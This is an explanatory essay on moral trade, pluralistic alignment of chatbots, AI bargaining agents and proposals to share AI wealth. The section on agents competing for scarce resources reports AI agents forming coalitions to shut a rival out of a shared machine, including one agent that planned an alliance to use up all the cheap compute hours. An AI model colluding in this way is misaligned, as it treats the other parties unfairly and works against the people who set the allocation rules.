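Moral trade can work even between opponents. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity on the opposite side of the same bill. Another colleague points out that the gifts would cancel out. Both donors think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the money instead. If the two campaigns are equally effective, the balance between them stays the same and Oxfam gains $2,000.

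The deal can still work if the donors disagree somewhat about how well each campaign uses money. Suppose each donor believes that their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Without the deal, each would expect the donations to have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own campaign. Each should still accept the deal if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar for their campaign.

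The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and a free trade has to leave both parties better off than that. This creates a problem of trust. If Rebecca never meant to donate, Christopher is giving up his campaign gift for nothing. Receipts can show that she paid Oxfam, but not what either of them would otherwise have done. Ord adds that people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

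Moral trade doesn't require wealth, since Rebecca and Christopher could make the same deal with $10 each. People have also traded votes, which are fixed in supply. Before the US presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each promised to vote for the other's candidate. The swaps gave Gore votes where they could decide the result, without reducing the national total Nader needed for federal funding.

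Great wealth could even make the gun deal harder. The donors need a third cause that both value, and in a world without poverty Oxfam might have little use for the $2,000. Polarization can also remove such causes. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that as more issues line up with party loyalty, opponents have fewer left to trade on.

In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine redirecting a $100 political donation to a charity they liked, provided that a donor on the other side did the same. The share who accepted was 86% for donations to political parties and 73% for donations to pro-life and pro-choice groups. Asked what might make them hesitate to redirect a party donation, 27% chose distrust of the other donor and only 4% chose betraying their own beliefs. The money was imaginary, so the acceptance rates probably overstate how many people would redirect a real donation.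 Repledge, a website for cancelling out opposing party donations, appeared before the 2012 election but never completed a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions stopped it, while Pelc reports that it ran out of funds.

### Paying people to live differently

Unlike separate islands, moral trade can change what other people do without forcing them. The campaigners against the bull festival could pay the villagers to give it up. Environmental groups already do something similar. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed in return to protect areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then.

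Abundance might not make it easier to buy out the festival. If everyone became ten times richer, the campaigners could offer ten times as much, but the villagers could also raise their price, like the islanders selling their sites. Pelc's discussion of rainforests suggests that a gap in wealth matters more than wealth itself. Norway pays Brazil to preserve forest partly because a poorer country has more to gain from clearing it. If Brazil grew richer, it might preserve more forest for its own reasons, and the two countries would have less to trade.

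Some villagers may also consider the festival sacred. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give it up in exchange for another sacred value. The campaigners might do better to help the village recover a shrine than to double their offer. They would also have to make sure that other villages didn't start bull festivals in order to be paid to end them.

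### What would be left to trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would still have reasons to trade once technology had advanced about as far as it can. One present reason might fade. Investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, and superintelligent advisers could bring their forecasts together. Four other differences would remain:

- **Resources.** Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, and others might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
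- **Places.** Some might care especially about our solar system, while others would be just as happy with a distant galaxy.
- **Timing.** Some might want goods soon, to benefit people alive now, and others might be willing to wait.
- **Risk.** Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group that doesn't mind the gamble could take the doubtful galaxies and leave the safe ones to others.

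Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, illustrates the first with two groups competing for the future. One wants paperclips and needs planets rich in iron and carbon, while the other wants happy simulated minds and needs stars for energy. If each starts with half the planets and half the stars, a swap could double what each can use. This holds for ten stars or ten billion, so the gain depends on the groups needing different resources, not on how many resources there are.

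The two sides could also look for a hybrid good, a use of resources that serves both value systems. In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, so they create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

Suppose both groups have linear preferences and each controls half of R units of resources. If each spends its half on its favourite use, each gets 0.5R in value. If they put everything into a hybrid that each considers 80% as good as its favourite use, each gets 0.8R, a gain of 60% whatever R is. Both groups gain from any hybrid that each considers more than half as good as its favourite use.

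Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect hybrid can only double what each of two equal parties gets. To multiply everyone's value by a hundred, a hybrid would have to be nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, and such a hybrid is unlikely to exist.

### Annie, Bob and Claudia

Two linear views may have no hybrid. Annie and Bob, from the first section, both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods. Forethought adds Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though she seems to have more in common with Bob, because a temple in an untouched forest could please both women fairly well, while no act of worship honours both gods. Forethought compares this to the "narcissism of small differences", in which people who agree about what matters quarrel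 over the details.

Tomasik shows how little such views can gain from a deal. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the first has twice the power. They could divide all resources two to one, or they could fight, with a two-thirds chance that the first takes everything. If both have linear preferences and fighting costs nothing, they should be indifferent between dividing the resources and fighting, even if the resources grow a thousandfold. The staple-maker would have something to offer only if it could design staples that held paperclips inside.

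Fighting usually destroys resources. If a war between two equal sides would destroy a tenth of everything, each could expect 45% of the original total by fighting and 50% by agreeing to split it. Annie and Bob therefore have a good reason to keep the peace, and it is just as good in a poor world as in a rich one.

Some parties might prefer to fight even then. Tomasik imagines one that values a mind by the square of its size. That party would value half of all matter only a quarter as much as the whole, so it would rather take an even chance of winning everything.

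### Gains that grow with the total

Abundance makes deals far more valuable when one side is easy to satisfy. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance. Someone who wants a single immortal copy of herself would much rather be guaranteed that copy than have a small chance of winning control of the universe.

To divide the benefits of a trade, *Stratified Utopia* uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is measured from what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point).

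Suppose a party with modest wants (the satiable preference r / (r + 1) from the first section) faces a party with linear preferences. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything. If they bargain instead, the Nash solution gives the modest party √(R + 1) − 1 units. The table shows how close each side gets to having everything it wants, first if they fight and then if they bargain. The last column shows the hybrid good described earlier, for two linear parties.

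| Total units | Modest party | Linear party | Each linear party with an 80% hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% → 50% | 50% → 67% | 50% → 80% |
| 99 | 50% → 90% | 50% → 91% | 50% → 80% |
| 9,999 | 50% → 99% | 50% → 99% | 50% → 80% |

With three units, the deal helps both sides but leaves them well short of what they want. Both get almost everything when there are 9,999 units, as in the Milky Way example. The hybrid has the same value in every row.

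If both sides had modest wants, abundance would make trade almost unnecessary. They could split their resources equally, or spend everything on a hybrid that each side values 80% as much as its own ideal. If they shared two units, the hybrid would raise each side from 50% satisfied to 62%, but if they shared 200, it would raise each only from 99.0% to 99.4%.

### Who has the power, and when they sign

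The disagreement point also makes the bargain depend on each side's power. In another of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, so with even odds each can expect 50 from a fight. They could instead agree to remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that this might be worth about 60 to each side.

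Tomasik also calculates what happens if the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning. For one illustrative curve of possible compromises, the Nash solution gives them 34 and the ecologists 88. With even odds, the same curve would give 61 and 63. The weaker side still gains from the deal but ends up with much less than it would at even odds. Tomasik accepts that compromises weight people by their power and thinks this is unavoidable. Wild animals have no power, so they get only what the welfarists can obtain for them.

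The timing of a deal matters too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes quasilinear preferences, written U = f(x) + g(y). The first term, f(x), levels off as someone buys more comforts for themselves. The second, g(y), keeps rising in proportion to what they spend on something else, such as a moral cause or a larger collection of galaxies. As the previous section mentioned, people with these preferences are easier to satisfy before they are rich.

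The difference can be large. For example, a woman might want a comfortable life and, much less strongly, shrines to herself. Her utility is 100x / (x + 1) + 0.01y, where x is the number of units spent on comfort and y the number spent on shrines. She is bargaining over 1,000 units with a group that has linear preferences and wants to fill the units with happy minds.

If both start with nothing and will get nothing if the talks fail, the Nash solution gives her about 31 units and the group 969. She spends all of hers on comfort and is about 90% as well off as if she had received everything.

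Now suppose she already has 99 units before they bargain, and keeps them if the talks fail. That is enough that she would spend anything more on shrines. The bargaining then concerns only her linear preference, so the Nash solution gives her 500 of the 1,000 units. Nearly half the space that would have gone to happy minds goes instead to shrines she hardly cares about.

Abundance helps moral trade when the parties have yet to divide it, but can hinder trade when they already have it. Suppose one party would get a utility of 97 by signing an agreement early and 104 by waiting. A 7% risk of ending up with nothing if she waits would be enough to cancel that advantage, so she has good reason to sign early.

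In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives another reason to start now. People don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they might agree today to follow a widely accepted way of reflecting but refuse later if they disliked where it led.

### Threats

The ability to make deals also makes extortion possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of what they own to people who make them.

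The harm from threats could outweigh the gains from trade. MacAskill considers a future in which carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources. This lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points for someone who weighs bad things and good things equally, but makes the whole future worse than nothing for someone who gives bad things a hundred times the weight.

The hybrid good raised each side from 50% of what it wanted to 80%. If bad things and good things carry equal weight, threats would have to use up about 17% of resources to cancel that gain. If bad things carry a hundred times as much weight, 0.3% would be enough. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones, so the threshold would be between about 3% and 6%.

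Abundance doesn't solve the problem of threats, and on some views it makes the problem worse. On these views, there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, and good things cannot make up for bad ones. Ten times the resources would add almost nothing good to a rich civilization already near the upper limit, but if threats kept using the same share of resources, they would do ten times the harm.

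Laws against threats would be the obvious remedy. Existing laws punish blackmail, but MacAskill notes that nobody has yet defined illegal threats in a way that covers every threat that destroys something of value. For example, a person may lawfully ask a friend for money and say he'll be miserable without it, even if this distresses the friend. Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a stricter law, or that it would last, but thinks it's worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some downsides.

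### A million owners of galaxies

The trades described so far involve things that one side values and the other doesn't, but Forethought's essay on moral public goods starts from something everyone values a little. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

In the example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with consensium, Forethought's term for something they all value, perhaps civilizations of happy people. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as consensium and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. All these preferences are linear.

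Acting alone, each owner fills their galaxy with copies, which we can value at 1 to them. A galaxy of consensium is worth only 0.001 to each owner. But if all million owners choose consensium, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are all quite selfish.

The gain depends on how many people share control, not on how much each owns. If each had ten galaxies, the value with and without the agreement would be ten times as large, so the gain would still be a thousandfold. With only 500 owners, the same agreement would be worth 0.5 to each, and they would do better to make copies. Annie and Bob might agree to fund happy civilizations instead of temples, but because there are only two of them, each would have to value those civilizations more than half as much as worship. If there were a million believers,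 each with a different god, they would need to value the civilizations only a tiny fraction as much as worship.

Some wealth is still necessary. In Forethought's second example, people also need basic goods, and ten billion of them have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total. If they coordinate, each person spends $100 on basic goods and the rest on consensium. If they had only $100 each, they would spend it all on basic goods. With $10,000 each but no coordination, they would buy no consensium, and neither would a single ruler who owned the whole $100 trillion.

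Every owner also has a reason to cheat. In the galaxies example, someone who secretly made copies of themselves while the others kept the agreement would end up with about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Forethought first expected that superintelligence would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but later changed its mind. A contract that everyone must sign fails if one person refuses, and if only 90% must sign, each person has a reason to leave it to others. In one of Forethought's calculations, 100 million people each stand to gain $900 from paying $1, and the chance that enough of them sign is 0.001%. People could even alter their own minds to stop wanting the shared good, then decline to pay and truthfully say they don't want it.

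Forethought therefore prefers a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on goods people vote for. This would work in the example, but it assumes that people will give more to good causes when their money achieves more. Many people today give roughly a fixed share of their income, however much it achieves. If that habit persists, coordination would not change what they fund.

The shared good might also turn out to be worthless or even harmful. Forethought mentions that people might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Someone who values a benefit to their own nation a hundred times as much as a benefit to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide.

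### Contracts, power and plenty

Moral trade depends mostly on institutions. The parties have to be able to enforce their agreements and rule out threats. Power also has to be fairly widely spread. When only a few people hold it, fewer views are represented in the bargain, and the million owners gain so much only because there are so many of them.

These requirements can conflict. A government strong enough to tax galaxies and punish extortion could also ban whatever the majority dislikes. MacAskill gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit although a minority values them highly and they may do little social harm. Constitutional limits could protect such minorities but would also restrict how the government could respond to threats.

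Distance makes agreements harder to enforce. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would need about 110 million years to travel to a central congress as radio signals and send back its decisions. The congress could send inspectors to check that each galaxy's inhabitants were keeping their promises, but inhabitants who had broken them could destroy the inspectors. He suggests dividing the universe before the first ships leave, or settling every galaxy with a mixture of factions who could watch one another. Either plan relies on digital minds keeping the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

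The material requirements of moral trade are smaller. Deals with people who are easily satisfied work far better when there is a lot to divide, and people need their basic needs met before they will give up much for a shared good. But hybrid goods and swaps of different resources work at any level of wealth.

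## AI models tuned to different people's values

In moral trade, each side gives something up. People who want different things from a chatbot often don't have to, because it can answer each of them differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of two people who write that they are struggling with a loss. One would find comfort in a reply about their faith, and the other would prefer a reply without religion. Each can have the reply they prefer without making the other worse off.

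Researchers use "pluralistic alignment" to mean the attempt to build models that reflect people's differing values. The term covers several aims, only some of which would give both mourners what they want.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three forms of pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

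- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer, such as expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions, or leaving access as it is. An answer is reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if many people would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, for example one that puts people with limited mobility first.
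- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, so do the model's answers.

Steering does the most to keep users from interfering with one another. An Overton answer puts every view in the same text, which helps a reader who wants to understand the dispute but may annoy one who wanted comfort. A distributional model is useful for predicting a poll, but a user who asks it for advice gets one view at random, possibly one they reject.

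### What researchers have measured

By default, chatbots express a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies to everyday requests, with some replies more traditional and others more secular, for example. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

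The models could write the missing replies. Sets of four ordinary replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the Overton form in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They had 1,208 Americans write their views on some of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well replies from eight models represented their views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike. A reply counted as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

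On gun control, participants fell into six groups. A reply that covered only the views of the largest group (61% of participants) and one small group (5%) would score two out of six, or 0.33. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over all the questions. Even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight replies included it, the score was only 0.69. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

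Training can widen the range of views a model presents. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a small model for covering more of the views on a reference list without repeating itself. The trained model scored 37% higher on an automated test than a model nearly seven times its size. Machines wrote the reference views, though people reviewed them, so the result is weaker evidence than ratings from people who hold those views.

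To steer a language model toward each user's values, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a questionnaire to measure how much 959 Americans cared about 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* reports tests with 152 of them, chosen because their answers differed widely. For each request for advice, the system identified the values at stake and told the model which two mattered most to that user. The strongest version also added a small trained component for each of those values.

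A second AI model rated the values in each answer. The correlation between the user's ranking of values and the answer's ranking rose from 0.13 without personalisation to 0.52 with it. Telling the first model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics left the correlation at 0.13. Human readers noticed less of a change, rating the two chosen values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale when the system used instructions alone.

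The match was worst for values such as power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these conflict with the models' cautious, considerate defaults. Better steering could fix the mismatch, but two colleagues who get excellent advice on winning the same promotion will still compete for it.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) worked on the third form by training a small model on US opinion polls, with the aim that its answers would split the way people's did. In one poll, for example, 54% of people called education spending a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. The average distance from the human answers, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen.

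A model can closely match a whole population's choices and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall 50% exactly right.

### Cheap enough for a poor world

Once a company has trained a model, any number of people can use it, as with the formula for a drug. Each answer takes some computing time that is then unavailable to other users, but tailoring the answer to a person's values need not take much more.

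In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) compared two ways of tailoring answers to users' tastes, which they estimated from about 128,000 votes on pairs of answers. The first method has ten models answer each request and picks the answer the user should like best. It beat the single best model 65% of the time, but it requires ten answers for every one the user reads. The second describes the user's tastes in the instructions to one model, and its answers won 68% of the time.

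These win rates are predictions from a statistical model of users' choices. They mostly concern features such as accuracy, length and links, and tastes in moral advice may be harder to describe. But the method that needs less computing did at least as well as the one that needs more, so personalisation doesn't depend on computing becoming abundant.

If 60% of mourners want a religious reply from a chatbot and 40% want a secular one, giving everyone the same reply disappoints at least 40% of them. Making everyone ten times richer would not change that percentage, but giving each mourner the kind of reply they want would reduce it to zero. Pluralistic alignment therefore avoids this kind of conflict without economic growth, as long as people can afford to use the model.

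Chatbots tuned to each claimant's values can give both claimants to the sacred hill prayers, sermons and a history of the hill in their own tradition. But if both ask their chatbots to book the hill for the same holy day, only one of them can have it.

### Other people's answers

Steering a model toward each user's values still leaves some choices that users have to share. The model needs a default for new users it knows nothing about, and a school may want one chatbot for all its pupils. Somebody must also decide which perspectives users may choose. Sorensen and colleagues suggest ruling out some, such as hate speech, but people disagree about which ones to rule out.

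Users may also care about what a chatbot writes for other people. Prude would presumably object to a chatbot writing a scandalous novel for Lewd, and no setting on Prude's own account would prevent it.

Some answers do affect other people directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that people are likely to find an answer more persuasive when it fits their values. A political campaign could tailor its answers to voters' values to win votes, and the losing side would have to live with the result.

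Personalisation can also work against Overton pluralism. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals their own belief. Such users might understand their neighbours less, even if they like the chatbot more, and so be poorly prepared to settle a dispute over a piece of land.

### Agents that want the same thing

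The limits of tuning AI models to different people's values are clearest when the models act for people as well as answering them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On? (2026)* lists products that already deal with others on a user's behalf, including one that disputes bills by phone and others that call restaurants to book tables. If ten users' agents apply for the same flat, nine of those users will not get it, however well each agent understands its user's values.

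Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained over people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told an AI model what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the employees again. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people were broadly satisfied with them.

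Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. In one case it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People did not notice the disadvantage, and on a seven-point fairness scale where 4 was fairest, they gave deals by the stronger agents an average of 4.05 and deals by the weaker ones 4.06.

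A good bargaining agent is therefore partly a positional good, since some of its value comes from being better than the agent on the other side. Even if a society became rich enough to give everyone last year's best agent, people with this year's would still get better prices. The rest of its value does not depend on rank, since people with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each, and a deal usually benefits both sides.

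The volunteers were colleagues getting rid of unwanted belongings, so no one's home or job was at stake. Competing for something scarce may also require different skills. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us (2026)* reports that an agent trained only on isolated negotiations reached far fewer agreements once rivals competed with it for limited demand.

For *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortage by giving coding agents separate tasks but only one machine to run programs on. Each agent had its own deadline and a budget of credits. Before each session, the agents asked for a place in the queue and made a bid. They could then send one another private messages and voted on the order.

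In more than 1,500 runs with eight models, agents often developed rules nobody had given them. They traded places, let a rival close to its deadline go first, and remembered favours from earlier tasks. One gave up an advantage to honour an old deal, writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Such rules depended on memory and appeared mainly in newer models. Agents that began with more credits did better early on but not later.

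Some agents also formed coalitions that gave the machine to a partner when an outsider had an equally good claim. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* includes a similar case, in which three agents competed for computing time. One planned to ally with another so that the two would use all eight remaining cheap hours and leave none for the third.

Agreements like these can settle some shortages but not others. Suppose two agents each need the machine for an hour, and one has a deadline in an hour and the other in three. If the agent with the earlier deadline goes first, both finish on time. If both deadlines are an hour away, one agent will miss its deadline whatever they agree. Abundance would end this conflict by providing a second machine, but it would not help two people whose agents are both applying for the same head teacher post, because only one applicant can get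 it.

The company that runs a marketplace can limit how much the strongest agents take. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies (2026)* suggests allocation caps or priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking all the appointment slots. But a cap has to apply to everyone, so users with different values need some way to agree on it.

### Choosing one rule for everyone

Some methods address that problem by asking the public to help choose a model's rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience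 and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It focused on preferences that participants shared, and it accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. It mentions offering several defaults as a future possibility, which would turn part of the problem back into one of giving different people different answers.

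Participants ranked replies by their own preferences, which may differ from the rule they would choose for everyone. A person might enjoy a one-sided political reply but not want the chatbot to send such replies to millions of voters. OpenAI's staff considered this kind of risk in an internal review, so the company had the final say.

Another method, Collective Constitutional AI, takes a model's written principles from members of the public. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that its developers had not directly tested whether the method makes a model represent more viewpoints.

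A third approach scores each option for each person and combines the scores with a formula. Sorensen and colleagues call these people a jury and warn that the choice of formula matters. Suppose ten people need one rule for how their agents book the sacred hill. Six belong to one faith, three belong to another, and the last is a hermit who wants to live there.

| Rule for the hill | Each of the six | Each of the three | The hermit | Average | Lowest |
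|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger faith always has it | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| The faiths alternate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| The hermit has it | 4 | 4 | 30 | 6.6 | 4 |

A majority vote gives the hill to the larger faith. Choosing the outcome with the highest average score gives it to the hermit, because one person with an extreme preference can outweigh nine others. A formula that protects whoever is worst off makes the faiths take turns. The last two methods assume that one person's score of 5 means the same as another's, and the hermit would have an incentive to exaggerate.

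Like coherent extrapolated volition, these procedures are meant to select one outcome for everyone, and none of them depends on abundance to do so. If growth multiplied every score by ten, each procedure would still select the same rule.

A group can look for a text that most of its members accept, rather than choose among fixed options. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy (2026)* scores such a text by the share of factions whose views it covers. In its example, four factions have five, four, two and two members. A text that covers only the two largest factions scores 0.5, although they include nine of the 13 people. A high score protects small groups, but there may be no text that covers both faiths' views on the hill.

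Giving each person their own answers can at least reduce how much people have to decide together. The ten could each choose how their own chatbot talks about God and vote only on the bookings.

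## Paying everyone a share of AI wealth

The ten people who share the hill could settle some of their other disputes with money. Several proposals would pay everyone an income from the wealth AI creates, so that people who lose their jobs to machines can still live well. The proposals differ in where the money comes from and who controls the companies that earn it, and some need far more growth than others.

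### A tax on companies and land

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners. He proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay it cash worth 2.5% of their land's value. The fund would distribute the shares and cash among all citizens over 18.

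Altman valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, then took off 15% because the tax would make them less attractive to own. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which Altman rounds to $13,500. Without any growth, the same calculation gives each adult $6,800, so the fund would still work in a poorer economy but would pay less.

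Altman relies on growth for a different purpose, to keep political peace. He argues that when an economy barely grows, people use their votes to take money from one another, and that "dogfights" become much rarer when everyone can gain. But he also expects people to keep voting themselves larger dividends, and he suggests a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate. Growth wouldn't remove that temptation, because in an economy a thousand times larger, the difference between a 2.5% tax and a 5% tax would be worth a thousand times as much.

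The tax would also slowly change who owns the companies. A shareholder's fraction of a company would halve in about 27 years if they bought no more shares. Altman would forbid citizens to sell or borrow against their future payments, but they could sell the shares they had already received. If most people sold them, ownership could gradually return to the rich.

### A promise made before the profits

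O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. A company with a small chance of ever earning such profits gives up little by signing early.

The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of world output. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion.

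O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to spend the money, and mention retraining as one use. The table shows how much each person would receive if the company divided the promised money equally among ten billion people.

| Profits as a share of world output | Amount owed | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | $0 |
| 1.9% (the paper's example) | $488 billion | $49 |
| 10% | $4.8 trillion | $485 |
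| 50% | $58 trillion | $5,845 |

The clause could pay for a lot of retraining, but it would give everyone enough to live on only if AI companies took over much of the world economy. The payments depend on a company's share of that economy, so a company that came to dominate it would owe money even if the economy as a whole had not grown.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that people whose living standards don't fall will be less likely to support drastic reactions to AI. They accept that taxation might be better overall and that companies might evade the clause. But campaigners would have to persuade only the companies, not a majority of voters, and the money could go to people in other countries. Altman's fund, by contrast, would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American company's AI.

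### Shares for rivals

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that would let people everywhere buy stock in the company or companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Governments and citizens of rival countries could buy stock too. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

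A Chinese pension fund that owned part of an American AI company would lose money if China sabotaged the company. Bostrom expects such stakes to reduce rivalry only "at the margins". He describes the model as "basically the status quo" and doesn't hold it with high conviction.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would spread the gains more widely than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that stock ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. An AI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96. People with no savings would still get nothing directly from open investment, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

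Neither comparison requires abundance, but Bostrom also considers a case of extreme abundance. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems, which would satisfy most wants unrelated to rank. He adds that many people do care about rank, and that the prospect of distant solar systems might not seem realistic enough to reassure governments today. Shares they already owned might reassure them more.

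### What AI companies propose now

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains. AI companies would partly fund it, and the returns would go directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this and its other ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the paper acknowledged a risk that the gains would concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

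Moon (2026) reported that by July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their stock to a US fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants them to give half of theirs. Schena (2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half.

Suppose such a fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. To pay 250 million adults the $13,600 each in Altman's earlier plan, a fund with a 5% stake would need the AI companies to be worth $1,360 trillion. A fund with a 50% stake would need them to be worth $136 trillion, so the smaller stake depends on much more growth to provide the same income. Prospect doubts that either stake would be a bargain, since the state might be acquiring part of very expensive businesses that "are spending billions to collect millions".

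Anthropic published its own proposals in June. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (Anthropic, 2026) says the central challenge is to share the gains rather than to stimulate growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned for three levels of US unemployment: 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. For the last, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* considers basic income, public investment funds and ways of sharing company stock, but the company says it is "less certain about the right answers". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

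Elon Musk goes further, predicting a "universal high income", with machines producing so much that everyone lives well. The investor Vinod Khosla, in an interview with Fortune (2026), asked why anyone should focus on efficiency if "extreme abundance" removes the need for it. One reason is that some things would still be scarce, and people would need a way to decide who gets them.

Altman has also suggested a "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. People who sold their share would have an ordinary income. Those who kept it could run AI agents, which might find them a better doctor or write a novel for them. If several people's agents were competing for the same flat, equal shares would make the competition fairer but would not increase the supply of flats.

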